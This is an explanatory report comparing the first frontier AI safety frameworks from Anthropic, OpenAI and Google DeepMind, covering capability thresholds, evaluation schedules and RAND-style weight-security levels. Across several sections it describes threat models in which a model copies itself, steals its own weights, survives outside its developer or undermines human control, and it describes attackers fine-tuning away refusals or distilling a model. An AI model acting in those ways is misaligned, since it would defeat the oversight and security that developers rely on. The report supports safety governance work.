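# How the first frontier AI safety frameworks tied capability thresholds to security and deployment safeguards

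## The first frameworks and the idea behind them

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds advanced AI models states in advance which dangerous abilities would require it to strengthen its protections, and what the stronger protections would be. Anthropic (2023), the maker of the Claude models, published the first, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed three months later, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. All three were voluntary, and each company wrote its own rules and would apply them itself.

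The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that is good at many kinds of task and equals or surpasses the most advanced models of its day. Training such a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights are expensive to produce, but they are only data, so anyone who copies them can run the model on other hardware and alter it.

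### Possessing a model and using it

A company can make a model safer to use without reducing the danger if its weights are stolen. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor customers for suspicious activity. But someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters and monitoring, and can remove the refusals with some further training. Google DeepMind gave this as its reason for protecting weights. Anthropic estimated that an attacker could almost certainly train the refusals away for less than 1% of the original training cost. It therefore decided to judge a model's danger by its underlying knowledge and abilities, whether or not the finished product would refuse dangerous requests.

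Anthropic divided the risks into two kinds. Deployment risks arise from active use of a model, by customers or by the company's own staff. Containment risks arise from merely possessing a model. The policy's examples are a thief using a stolen model to help produce weapons of mass destruction and a model escaping on its own during internal use. The boundary is not perfectly clean, since a rogue employee's misuse counts as a deployment risk and an escape counts as a containment risk, though both happen inside the company while the model is running. The division matters in practice because deployment measures determine when the company may use a model, while containment measures determine when it may train one or continue training it.

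Of the two containment dangers, Anthropic was much more worried in 2023 about a malicious or careless person running a stolen copy of a model than about a model escaping on its own. The company grades its safeguards in AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 for its models at the time and ASL-3 as the next level. It thought a model at the ASL-3 threshold was unlikely to get past even simple measures against stealing its own weights, and unlikely to survive for long in the outside world if it did.

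OpenAI made the same distinction in almost the same words. Its "containment measures" reduce the risks of possessing a frontier model, and its "deployment mitigations" reduce the risks of active use. It listed examples of both together, including tighter internal compartments, refusals and the removal of material from training data, without saying which category each belonged to. Google DeepMind used a narrower first category, "security mitigations", which covers only keeping the weights from leaving the company. The UK government added that some models may be dangerous merely to hold, while others pose a significant risk only if a company deploys them very widely or irreversibly, such as by publishing the weights.

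### The if-then form

Each framework is built on conditional promises, and a complete promise has four parts. The company describes a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability. It runs tests, usually called evaluations, to see whether a model has reached or is close to that level. It names the safeguard that the level requires. And it says what it will do if the safeguard is not ready. A framework without the last part would be much weaker, because a company whose model crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards could admit the fault and keep building.

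The fullest early illustration is in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a post that the organisation published under its earlier name, ARC Evals. Suppose that a language model could lead a would-be terrorist in detail through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. Its developer would then need two things:

- confidence that no user, inside or outside the company, could get such help, whether through usage restrictions, monitoring or very reliable refusals;
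- information security strong enough that no malicious actor could steal the weights or otherwise get round those restrictions.

A developer that lacked the safeguards on use could not deploy the model, even internally. If it lacked the security, it would have to protect the existing weights as well as it could and build no more models with that ability until its security was sufficient. With both, it could keep offering the model. METR thought this worth allowing because models with that ability would probably also have very beneficial ones, for example in medical research.

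METR's other example was a model able to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles in the wild. The safeguard was mostly security, since the weights would need protection from thieves and possibly from the model itself. METR could name no adequate safeguard for some imaginable abilities. It suggested that a developer might commit to an indefinite pause if a model could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so hasten that danger.

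The scheme depends on tests giving warning early enough. Anthropic therefore planned to set a warning threshold below the dangerous level. It measured the gap in effective compute, a measure of the scale of training that counts better methods as well as more computation. It would test a model after every fourfold increase, and it aimed to set the warning threshold about a sixfold increase before the dangerous level. If a model crossed the warning threshold just after one test, the next test would come at four times the effective compute, still short of the sixfold increase. Anthropic would also test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress, with warnings designed to trigger at least that far ahead, which guarantees less margin than Anthropic's figures. OpenAI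 promised more frequent tests, including one whenever effective compute had more than doubled, and forecasts of future risk could also trigger some of its safeguards.

These numbers are only as reliable as the evaluations behind them. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could yet establish a true upper bound on a generative model's capabilities. METR was unsure whether anyone could build tests that catch the early signs without constant false alarms. The UK government asked for thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them, but it also doubted that any fixed set of tests would detect every risk reliably enough.

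### Where the form came from

ARC Evals, which tested models for dangerous abilities, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and became a separate nonprofit, METR, in December 2023. Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the approach, although Anthropic's own policy took effect a week before ARC Evals' post on responsible scaling, dated 26 September 2023. METR in turn credited much of the intellectual content to the researcher Paul Christiano. *Scaling AI Safely*, an analysis from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that ARC Evals also helped Anthropic write its policy, and finds that OpenAI's framework is similar in structure to the ARC Evals outline despite its new vocabulary. Google DeepMind thanked METR for its expertise and cited both of the earlier frameworks. Because the three companies did not arrive at the same form independently, their agreement is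 weak evidence that the form is right.

METR, then called ARC Evals, thought people who disagreed about the danger could support the same policy. Those who thought the alarm premature could accept it because development would continue unless dangerous abilities appeared, and those who wanted a moratorium could accept it because development would then halt. METR said this holds only if the evaluations are accurate. To address the objection that careful companies would slow down while careless ones pressed on, it suggested an escape clause. A developer could keep scaling if it had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger from its rivals and told its employees, its board and state authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Some readers worried that METR was offering voluntary policies in place of regulation or an immediate pause, and a month later it edited the post to state that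 it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation.

Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the US government's biosafety levels, which set out how laboratories must handle dangerous biological materials, with stricter precautions at each level. An ASL, like a biosafety level, is a set of safeguards, so "an ASL-3 model" is shorthand for a model whose abilities call for the ASL-3 safeguards. The analogy fails at the upper end because the highest biosafety levels deal with pathogens that already exist, whereas the higher ASLs deal with systems that nobody has built. Anthropic therefore specified ASL-2 and ASL-3 in 2023 and committed to defining ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

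Governments soon took up the idea. The UK had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and it announced the results on 27 October in *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The same day, it released a paper on emerging processes that lists nine processes for managing risk, the first of which is "responsible capability scaling". This process includes setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific mitigations at each threshold, and preparing to pause if those mitigations are not in place. All nine processes were optional. Google DeepMind later used the term "responsible capability scaling" for the principles behind its own framework.

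### The four texts and their status

The comparison below covers the three original frameworks and Anthropic's October 2024 revision. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) takes its plainest terms for the if-then form from that revision. A Capability Threshold defines when the company should upgrade its protections, and the Required Safeguards set the standard those protections should meet.

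| Text | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Policy in force |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 | Beta, a "living document" |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Exploratory, with implementation aimed for early 2025 |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.0 | October 2024 | Policy in force, replacing 1.0 |

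A framework's formal status affects how far its promises can be relied on. Anthropic called its policy a public commitment, and the board of directors had to approve any changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body of the company. Even so, the policy changed little when it took effect. It dealt mainly with future models, and Anthropic had already promised elsewhere many of the measures required at ASL-2, the level it assigned to Claude 2, its model at the time. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 requirements to become a real constraint within a year or two.

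OpenAI labeled its framework "beta" but wrote the rules in the present tense, as limits on which models it could deploy or develop further rather than as proposals. The scale for measuring risk was uncertain. OpenAI called its estimates of the risk levels speculative, and the sample scorecard has the letters X and Y where test results would go.

Among the first frameworks, Google DeepMind's committed the company to the least immediate action. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote that the risks were beyond the reach of existing models and that they hoped to have the framework fully implemented by early 2025. In the summer of 2024, readers could therefore hold the company to little more than a plan. Google DeepMind (2025) published version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, so version 1.0 was fully implemented only briefly, if at all. In the same month that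 version 1.0 appeared, sixteen companies pledged at a summit in Seoul to publish their own frameworks.

### What counted as a catastrophe

None of these texts covers the everyday harms of AI, such as bias or misinformation, for their own sake. Anthropic limited its commitments to catastrophic risks, which it defined as devastation on the scale of several thousand deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An AI model must directly cause the harm, and the harm must be one that would not have happened without the model. Anthropic explicitly excluded broader social processes in which AI plays an indirect part, which it considered important but left to other work.

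OpenAI used the same sum of money but didn't specify a number of victims, referring only to the severe harm or death of "many individuals". It explicitly included existential risk and left out Anthropic's condition of direct causation. It also covered more subjects, tracking persuasion as a category of catastrophic risk partly because a sufficiently persuasive model could sway elections. The successor to that framework, OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, specified the death or grave injury of thousands of people. Google DeepMind wrote of "severe" risks and gave no figure for deaths or money. It set thresholds by working backwards from the harm, tracing the main routes by which a model could do serious damage and identifying the minimum set of abilities each route needs. Two people who disagree about what is severe could apply this method and arrive at different thresholds.

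A definition of this sort specifies how large a harm must be, but not how likely it must be before a company acts. Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Scaling*, criticized Anthropic's first policy on this point. They cited a 2016 survey by Flamberg and colleagues of the risks that other industries and various countries tolerate. The highest tolerated frequency for accidents killing a thousand people or more ranged from one in ten thousand a year to one in ten billion a year. Anthropic's early guess at an ASL-4 threshold was that AI would have become the primary source of national security risk in some major area. Anderson-Samways and colleagues interpreted this to mean that AI would add about as much risk as already existed without it. Research they cited put the existing risk of a biological catastrophe at around one in a hundred a year, a hundred times the most lenient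 figure in the survey. Estimates of that baseline vary widely, and they also objected that a company could choose the one that suited it. However, their comparison is for a model without safeguards, so it does not measure the risk Anthropic was prepared to accept after applying them.

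## Which capabilities called for which safeguards

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind worried about similar abilities: helping people make weapons, helping them attack computer systems, and acting or doing AI research without human help. They connected those abilities to safeguards differently. In 2023 Anthropic had one package of safeguards, and either of two triggers would require all of it. OpenAI scored each model with and without its safeguards and used the two scores for different decisions. Google DeepMind described both but did not decide which safeguards went with which abilities.

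### Anthropic's single package

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model required the ASL-3 safeguards if access to it would substantially increase the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. An ability counted even if it appeared only after further work on the model, such as fine-tuning or connecting it to tools, as long as that work cost less than 1% of what the original training cost.

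The misuse trigger covered models that raised the risk by making an existing capability available to more people, making attacks cheaper or making new kinds of attack possible. Anthropic measured the added risk against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks, and it expected non-state attackers, such as terrorist groups, to benefit first. It excluded other companies' language models from this baseline to avoid a race to the bottom. A model could drop back to ASL-2 if defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find, but not because a competitor had released an equally dangerous model.

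In September 2023, Anthropic had not settled how large an increase in misuse risk counts as substantial. In each field, it planned to work out who might attempt which attack, then decide which model improvements would push the risk past an acceptable point, and then find measurable signs of those improvements. It had started with biological weapons. It warned of "fundamental uncertainties and disagreements about every layer" of this work, so the misuse trigger was closer to a research programme than to a pass-or-fail test.

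A model met the replication threshold if it passed half of a set of tasks that a human specialist could each finish in roughly two to eight hours. The five example tasks included adding a feature to an open-source web framework and building a simple worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, to install a language-model agent on unprotected computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic thought developers could easily improve on a 10% success rate. With five tasks, a model could therefore reach ASL-3 with three successes in fifty attempts. Anthropic set the bar low on purpose, as part of its safety margin, and described the five tasks as placeholders that would almost certainly change.

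Either trigger brought the same obligations. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to make its weights hard for non-state attackers to steal and expensive for states to steal, and it had to define the next level, ASL-4. It could deploy the model only if experts had tried and failed to get catastrophic help from it. A single package avoids arguments about which safeguard belongs to which ability, but it fits some cases poorly. A model that passed the computer tasks but had no useful knowledge of weapons would still have needed many hours of red-teaming by weapons specialists.

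### OpenAI's two scores

OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It planned to score each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in every category. The framework required additional safeguards for any model that scored High or Critical in at least one category.

| Category | High | Critical |
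|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Finds and develops valuable attacks on well-defended targets without human help, or carries out such an attack from a detailed plan | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in all software, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal |
| CBRN | Enables an expert to develop a new threat, or anyone with basic training in the field to create a threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or anyone at all to create a known one, or completes the engineering work without human help |
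| Persuasion | Matches the persuasiveness of a "country-wide change agent" | Can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
| Model autonomy | Completes open-ended AI research tasks that are a significant step towards self-improvement | Survives and copies itself in the outside world with minimal instruction, steals its own weights, or does AI research entirely on its own |

In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the document but thought the Critical thresholds were too high, since a mistake at that level could mean losing everything. thezvi also objected to the High threshold for autonomy. Comparing the framework with Anthropic's replication test gives this objection some support, because OpenAI placed self-replication at Critical and its High level for autonomy concerned only AI research. A model that could rent a cloud server and complete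 long chains of actions, but could not do novel research, scored Medium for autonomy and triggered no extra protection. Some models that met Anthropic's replication trigger might therefore have needed none under OpenAI's framework.

The two scores came from running the same evaluations on different versions of a model. For the pre-mitigation score, OpenAI would test the model without safeguards, including copies fine-tuned for the particular kind of misuse. For the post-mitigation score, it would test the model with its safeguards in place. Three rules followed:

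- If the pre-mitigation score reached High or Critical, OpenAI had to harden its security against theft.
- It could deploy a model only if the post-mitigation score was Medium or lower.
- It could develop a model further only if the post-mitigation score was High or lower, although it could still do work that made the model safer.

Basing security on the pre-mitigation score makes sense, because someone who steals the model can remove its safeguards. The case for basing the development limit on the post-mitigation score is less obvious. OpenAI could keep developing a model with Critical underlying abilities if it judged that safeguards had reduced the risk to High. It also wanted dependable evidence that such a model would not begin a Critical task unless explicitly told to.

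In an example from OpenAI, a newly trained model scores High for persuasion. The company must protect the weights from the people likely to want them, probably foreign disinformation groups, and delay release until safeguards reduce the score to Medium. Those safeguards could include limiting access to trusted users. The category affected which attackers the security had to stop, but the limits on release and development were the same for all four categories.

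In a February update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) restated the limits on deployment and development as its current rules, so this part of the beta framework lasted more than a year.

### Google DeepMind's missing connection

Google DeepMind described seven Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), its term for capability thresholds, in four domains:

- **Autonomy:** acquiring resources and using them to run additional copies of itself on rented hardware.
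- **Biosecurity:** significantly helping a non-expert to develop known biological threats, and significantly helping an expert to develop new ones that could cause a very severe incident.
- **Cybersecurity:** fully automating opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations, and enabling an amateur to carry out sophisticated attacks, for example on critical national infrastructure.
- **Machine learning research:** significantly accelerating AI research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, and fully automating it at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

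Google DeepMind already tested its models for abilities related to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had not yet set thresholds for these abilities but was considering doing so later.

The same document had five levels of weight security, numbered 0 to 4, and four levels of deployment safeguards, numbered 0 to 3. Google DeepMind did not assign any of these levels to any CCL and listed that mapping as future work. The only fixed connection was between the two scales, since the third deployment level included the third security level to protect against improper access inside the company. If a model passed the early-warning tests for a CCL, staff would write a response plan based on the results, the CCL and the intended deployment context.

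Google DeepMind's stated reason for waiting to choose safeguards was that the right ones depend on how a company develops and offers a model. It also wanted to balance lower risk against access and innovation. The reason is a fair one, especially for deployment safeguards, because the same ability is more dangerous in a public product than in a trial with a few vetted users. But a company that chooses safeguards after seeing the test results has promised much less in advance, and it makes the choice when it already has a valuable model and strong commercial reasons to release it.

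In February 2025, version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework specified the security levels that its capability thresholds called for. It used a scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from SL1 to SL5 according to the strength of the attacker that the defences should stop. For deployment, it dropped numbered levels. Staff would instead develop safeguards for the particular capability and write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk was acceptable, which an internal governance body would have to approve before general release. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, keeps the same basic arrangement with some higher security levels.

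| Capability | Security level in version 2.0 (February 2025) | Security level in version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Help with CBRN attacks | SL2 | 2+ |
| Cheap or automated attacks on poorly defended organisations | SL2 | No separate CCL |
| Help with high-impact cyberattacks | SL2 | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | No CCL | 2+ |
| Substantial acceleration of AI development | SL3 | 3 |
| Full automation of AI research | SL4 | 4 |

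Version 2.0 recommended lower security levels than a reader of version 1.0 might have expected. In 2024, Google DeepMind estimated that its first step above normal industry practice was roughly equivalent to RAND's third level. A year later, it recommended the second level for three of the five misuse CCLs, including the one for mass-casualty weapons.

Google DeepMind reasoned that the people who would gain most from help with such weapons have few resources and probably couldn't steal a well-protected model. For cyberattacks, it argued that defenders would benefit from AI too and that stronger security would slow innovation. The argument about weapons has a gap, because a more capable thief could steal the weights and publish or sell them. Google DeepMind acknowledged that a leak could be highly damaging. Level 2+ in version 3.1 partly closes the gap by adding measures against insiders and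 well-resourced non-state attackers.

The thresholds changed along with the safeguards. By version 2.0, Google DeepMind had dropped the CCL for autonomy and replaced the two biological thresholds with a single CBRN one. It also introduced two thresholds for models that might deliberately undermine human control. It paired the first with automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning but had no safeguard yet for the second. The example figure for accelerated AI research went from a tripling in version 1.0 to a doubling in version 2.0, and version 3.1 has no figure. The current definition also requires that people have already used the model to accelerate AI development, so the ability to do so is no longer enough, although earlier alert thresholds should still give some warning.

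Google DeepMind calls these security levels recommendations for the whole industry and thinks they will have little social value unless other developers also adopt them. The mapping that was missing in 2024 now exists, but as a default. The company can accept a different level of security from the one it recommends if, for example, the protection matches that of other models with similar abilities, or the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

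### Anthropic's separate requirements

Anthropic's revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October, sets required safeguards for each capability threshold. It divides the ASL-3 safeguards into a Security Standard, which protects the model weights, and a Deployment Standard, which covers use by customers and staff. A threshold can require one without the other. Anthropic wanted to match safeguards to particular abilities rather than to broad classes of model.

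Anthropic's threshold for CBRN weapons requires both the security and deployment standards. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, produce or use such weapons. Anthropic compares what these people could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, given money and up to a year. It chose both standards because the ability could greatly increase the number of people who could do this kind of damage, and it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve to match. It was still unsure exactly where to set the threshold, so it kept a confidential list of specific abilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards.

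The threshold for automated AI research was new. A model reaches it if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, which Anthropic defined as fitting two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic estimated that over that period training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8, and improvements after training contributed a factor of about 3. Multiplied together, these give roughly 35-fold annual growth in effective compute, so two years of progress is 35 squared, or about a thousandfold.

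The threshold for automated AI research required at least the ASL-3 Security Standard. Anthropic expected to also need security strong enough to stop states from stealing the weights, and a strong argument that the model was not pursuing goals of its own. The threshold did not require the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. One likely reason is that Anthropic designed that standard to stop users from extracting dangerous help, whereas the main worry about automated research was that AI capabilities would advance too fast for anyone to manage.

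Anthropic's policy set no separate threshold for cyber operations. In 2023 they fell under the general misuse trigger, so a model that greatly increased the risk of catastrophic cyberattacks would have needed the whole ASL-3 package. In 2024 Anthropic promised only to keep assessing the risk, with tests that might be run before or after release. It thought the right threshold and safeguards were unclear, and that defenders might benefit enough from the same abilities to make stronger safeguards unnecessary. Anthropic also left out persuasion, one of OpenAI's four categories, because it did not think anyone understood the subject well enough yet.

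Anthropic turned the replication trigger into a checkpoint, which a model would reach when it could complete, without help, a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. Anthropic would then test for the full AI research threshold, specify that threshold's safeguards in more detail and consider whether it needed new thresholds, including one for replication. It also aimed to have met, or be close to meeting, the ASL-3 Security Standard by then. Anthropic said it had adopted the original trigger to have some threshold while it learned more about the danger, and that it no longer believed abilities at that level needed ASL-3 safeguards.

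That may well have been right. Even in 2023, Anthropic thought such a model was unlikely to survive for long in the outside world. But the tasks in the original test also took two to eight hours, so the company had relaxed the consequences of reaching roughly the same level of skill. A condition for further training became a security target and a reason to run more tests.

The revision was stricter in another respect. The 2023 policy relied on tests that Anthropic specified in advance. The revision requires Anthropic to make a positive case that a model is far enough from each threshold, and if it cannot, to act as though the model has crossed it. A model can therefore need ASL-3 safeguards even if no one has shown that it is dangerous. Anthropic made this change because fixed tests could miss new risks or overstate known ones, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to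 approve each version. The drawback is that the outcome depends less on a published score and more on the judgment of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy.

### The four texts side by side

The companies planned to test for early signs of each capability, so most of the requirements below would take effect before a model became fully dangerous.

| Text | Capability | Weight security | Limit on training | Limit on release |
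|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Substantial increase in misuse risk, or early signs of replication | Hard for non-state attackers to defeat, expensive for states | ASL-3 containment measures and a definition of ASL-4 must come first | ASL-3 deployment measures must come first, including expert red-teaming that finds no catastrophic misuse |
| OpenAI, 2023 | High in any category before safeguards | Hardened against theft | None at this level | Only if safeguards bring the score to Medium or lower |
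| OpenAI, 2023 | Critical in any category before safeguards | Hardened against all newly relevant attackers | Only if safeguards bring the score to High or lower, with evidence that the model will not start Critical tasks uninstructed | Only if safeguards bring the score to Medium or lower |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Any of seven CCLs | An "appropriate" level, not specified | Appropriate security must come before the model reaches the CCL | Appropriate deployment safeguards must come first |
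| Anthropic, October 2024 | Help with CBRN weapons for people with basic technical training | ASL-3 Security Standard | No equally or more capable model until the security standard is in place | ASL-3 Deployment Standard |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Automated or dramatically faster AI research | At least the ASL-3 Security Standard, probably more | No equally or more capable model until the security standard is in place | No higher deployment standard, but probably an argument about misaligned goals |
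| Anthropic, October 2024 | Software tasks of two to eight hours (checkpoint) | Aim to meet or nearly meet the ASL-3 Security Standard | None | None |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Cyber operations | None set | None set | None set |

In its November 2024 comparison of company policies, METR counted only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having published detailed commitments linking capability thresholds to safeguards. It mentioned one other relevant document, the *AGI Readiness Policy* of the company Magic, for its promise not to deploy frontier coding models before evaluating them for dangerous capabilities. Such a promise requires testing before release but does not specify which safeguards the company must adopt if the results are bad.

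### An example from biology

All four texts cover a model that could help someone with only an introductory biology course make a known biological threat. OpenAI defined High CBRN risk in almost exactly these terms. It would have to harden its security by the time a model reached that level, but it could continue developing the model. It could release the model only if safeguards lowered the score to Medium, the level at which a model gives meaningful help only to experts. If the model could help people with no training, its pre-mitigation score would be Critical, and OpenAI would also have to reduce the risk to High before continuing development.

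Anthropic's 2023 policy did not mention introductory courses, but such a model would very likely increase the risk substantially compared with a textbook or a search engine. All the ASL-3 safeguards would then apply, and Anthropic would have to pause training if its security was not ready. The same capability therefore directly limited training at Anthropic but not at OpenAI, where that limit began one level higher.

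Under Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, the model would have reached the critical capability level (CCL) for helping amateurs. The company would then have had to apply appropriate security and deployment safeguards, but nobody outside it could have known which of its levels that meant. In February 2025, Google DeepMind began recommending RAND's second security level for models that substantially increase a poorly resourced person's ability to cause mass casualties. It now recommends level 2+. The deployment safeguards still depend on the safety case for the particular model.

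Under its 2024 revision, Anthropic would have to apply both ASL-3 standards. The threshold concerns helping people with an undergraduate science degree, and a model that can guide someone with less training can presumably guide them too. The summary of the threshold refers to helping people create or obtain weapons *and* deploy them, while the full definition has "obtaining, producing, *or* deploying". A model that helped someone make a weapon but not use it would therefore meet the full definition but arguably not the summary. The full definition should probably take precedence, because the summary refers readers to it.

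The frameworks differed more on models that help only experts. OpenAI rated help with known threats as Medium risk, which was low enough for release, and METR notes that o1-preview and o1-mini received this rating in September 2024. Help with *new* threats counted as High for OpenAI and had its own CCL in the first version of Google DeepMind's framework, while Anthropic's 2023 trigger covered new methods of attack in general terms. But Anthropic's 2024 threshold concerned people with basic technical backgrounds, and Google DeepMind's 2025 replacement concerned people with few resources. Neither clearly covered a model that helps an experienced, well-funded scientist create something new. Anthropic was still working on thresholds for ASL-4, which could have filled this gap in its policy.

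## Protecting model weights from theft

Every other safeguard depends on weight security, because the company's filters and monitoring don't apply to a stolen copy. A thief could also remove the model's refusals, which Anthropic estimated would cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

That is cheap compared with what the thief saves on training. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) gives reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, so 1% would be about $780,000 and $2 million. Running the model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The thief would also need the model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts, but companies find that harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights.

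A company also can't undo a theft of its weights, whereas it can patch a jailbreak, a trick that gets round a model's refusals. It may not even know that the weights were copied. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, pointed out that a skilled intruder can copy them without altering the original file. RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

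RAND concentrated on weights partly because a company has a realistic chance of protecting them. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice or block, and most people who work with a model never need to read them directly. The architecture and training data are harder to protect, since an engineer could memorize the architecture and much of the data comes from public sources. The main obstacle to protecting weights is that customers expect the model to be online, so the company can't keep it on an isolated machine.

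### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND published an interim working paper in October 2023 and the full report in May 2024. Companies have good reasons to keep the details of their security private, but outsiders then can't tell how much protection a promise to "harden security" would provide. RAND wanted to give companies and policymakers a shared language for describing security. It sorted attackers into five classes by their skill and resources, and graded defences by the class they should stop.

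| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

SL1 requires little beyond ordinary precautions, such as prompt software updates. SL2 requires a professional security programme across the company. At SL3, staff and software use the model through interfaces that prevent them from copying the weights. The highest levels require much stricter measures, such as physical limits on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights, and completely isolated networks for research and training.

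The scale relies on expert judgment. The RAND study identified 38 distinct ways to attack a company's weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study. RAND included a method if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for real cases that were not public. Experts then estimated whether each class of attacker could carry out each method.

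RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. They sometimes disagreed significantly, most commented on only a minority of the attacks, and the published scores are rough averages. A company that claims to have reached SL3 is therefore claiming that its defences match what informed people think would stop a criminal gang. This is more useful than a general promise of strong security, but it is based on expert judgement rather than a measured rate of failure.

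### Anthropic's two standards in 2023

Anthropic published its first policy a month before the working paper came out, but it had consulted the researchers writing the RAND report about its ASL-3 security measures and based its lists of controls on their forthcoming text. ASL-2 was meant to stop opportunistic attackers, so it was close to SL2. ASL-3 was meant to make theft unlikely to succeed for non-state attackers and significantly expensive for states, so it was close to SL3 with some extra protection.

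Anthropic didn't think that merely possessing the models of 2023 posed a significant risk of catastrophe. At ASL-2, it protected model weights as core intellectual property, as it had already committed to do. The theft of an ASL-3 model would be more serious, because someone could use the model as a weapon. Anthropic also saw a small risk that later improvements, whose size was hard to predict, could enable such a model to survive and spread by itself.

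The appendix to the policy lists controls for both levels, and a company at ASL-3 would need all of them.

| Area | ASL-2 | Added at ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Strict rules on copies, with storage only on approved systems | Central storage, with access through managed interfaces instead of downloads |
| Staff | Access tied to job roles, security training, an insider risk programme | Sensitive actions that need more than one person, and incentives to report risks |
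| Software | Regular updates, disk encryption, reviews of suppliers | An inventory of every component, cryptographic signatures on software, computers that run only approved programs |
| Premises and hardware | Visitor logs and restrictions | Sweeps for intrusions, hardened devices, security-minded manufacturers |
| Testing and detection | External reviews, bug bounties, incident reporting | A dedicated team of in-house attackers with access to design and code, decoy systems, searches for signs of a break-in |

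Some controls addressed ways to copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In a distillation attack, someone sends a model a very large number of queries and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic promised to monitor for this at ASL-2 and, at ASL-3, to limit how many queries each set of credentials could make. It would also restrict knowledge of its training techniques and settings to staff who needed it, because this knowledge could help someone else build a dangerous model. It had begun doing this by September 2023 but was still aiming to fully separate access to its code.

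Anthropic counted hacker groups, terrorists and industrial spies as non-state attackers, but left out about ten groups that had the resources or backing of a state. It required less protection against states and these groups because it expected models to increase the danger from ordinary non-state attackers first. At higher safety levels, it would consider how to avoid strengthening states and state-backed groups too. A state willing to spend enough could therefore steal an ASL-3 model without Anthropic having broken its policy.

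The policy includes a tentative sketch of ASL-4, where this would change. Security would have to exceed that of the strongest technology companies of the day. Theft would have to be prohibitively costly for a state even if a significant number of employees, and the model itself, were helping. Possible measures included:

- rooms that meet the physical standards of intelligence agencies;
- software protection suitable for Top Secret information or higher;
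- confidential computing, in which special hardware protects data even while a program is using it;
- break-in tests by experts who start with access to privileged internal accounts.

Outside auditors would check the measures, because a failure at such a company could greatly harm everyone else. Anthropic expected to need new security research and several years of planning. This was only a guess at what ASL-4 might involve, but it shows that the company thought ASL-3 was far from stopping a determined state.

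### OpenAI's asset protection

OpenAI called its rule for weight security "asset protection". The rule applied once a model reached High risk before safeguards, or once OpenAI forecast that it would. By the time the model reached that level, OpenAI had to have security designed to stop people from bypassing its safeguards by stealing the model. Its Security team would choose the necessary network and computing controls and put them in place.

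The framework lists three things that the rule "might require":

- tighter compartments inside the company, including immediate limits on who could see weights or algorithmic secrets, and a strict approval process;
- running the model only in restricted environments, with strong technical controls over what it can do;
- giving information security controls a higher priority.

The first is a standard defence against theft, and Anthropic's policy includes a similar measure. The second mainly limits how people use the model, although running it in fewer places also leaves thieves fewer places to attack. The third describes an intention and could mean almost any amount of work.

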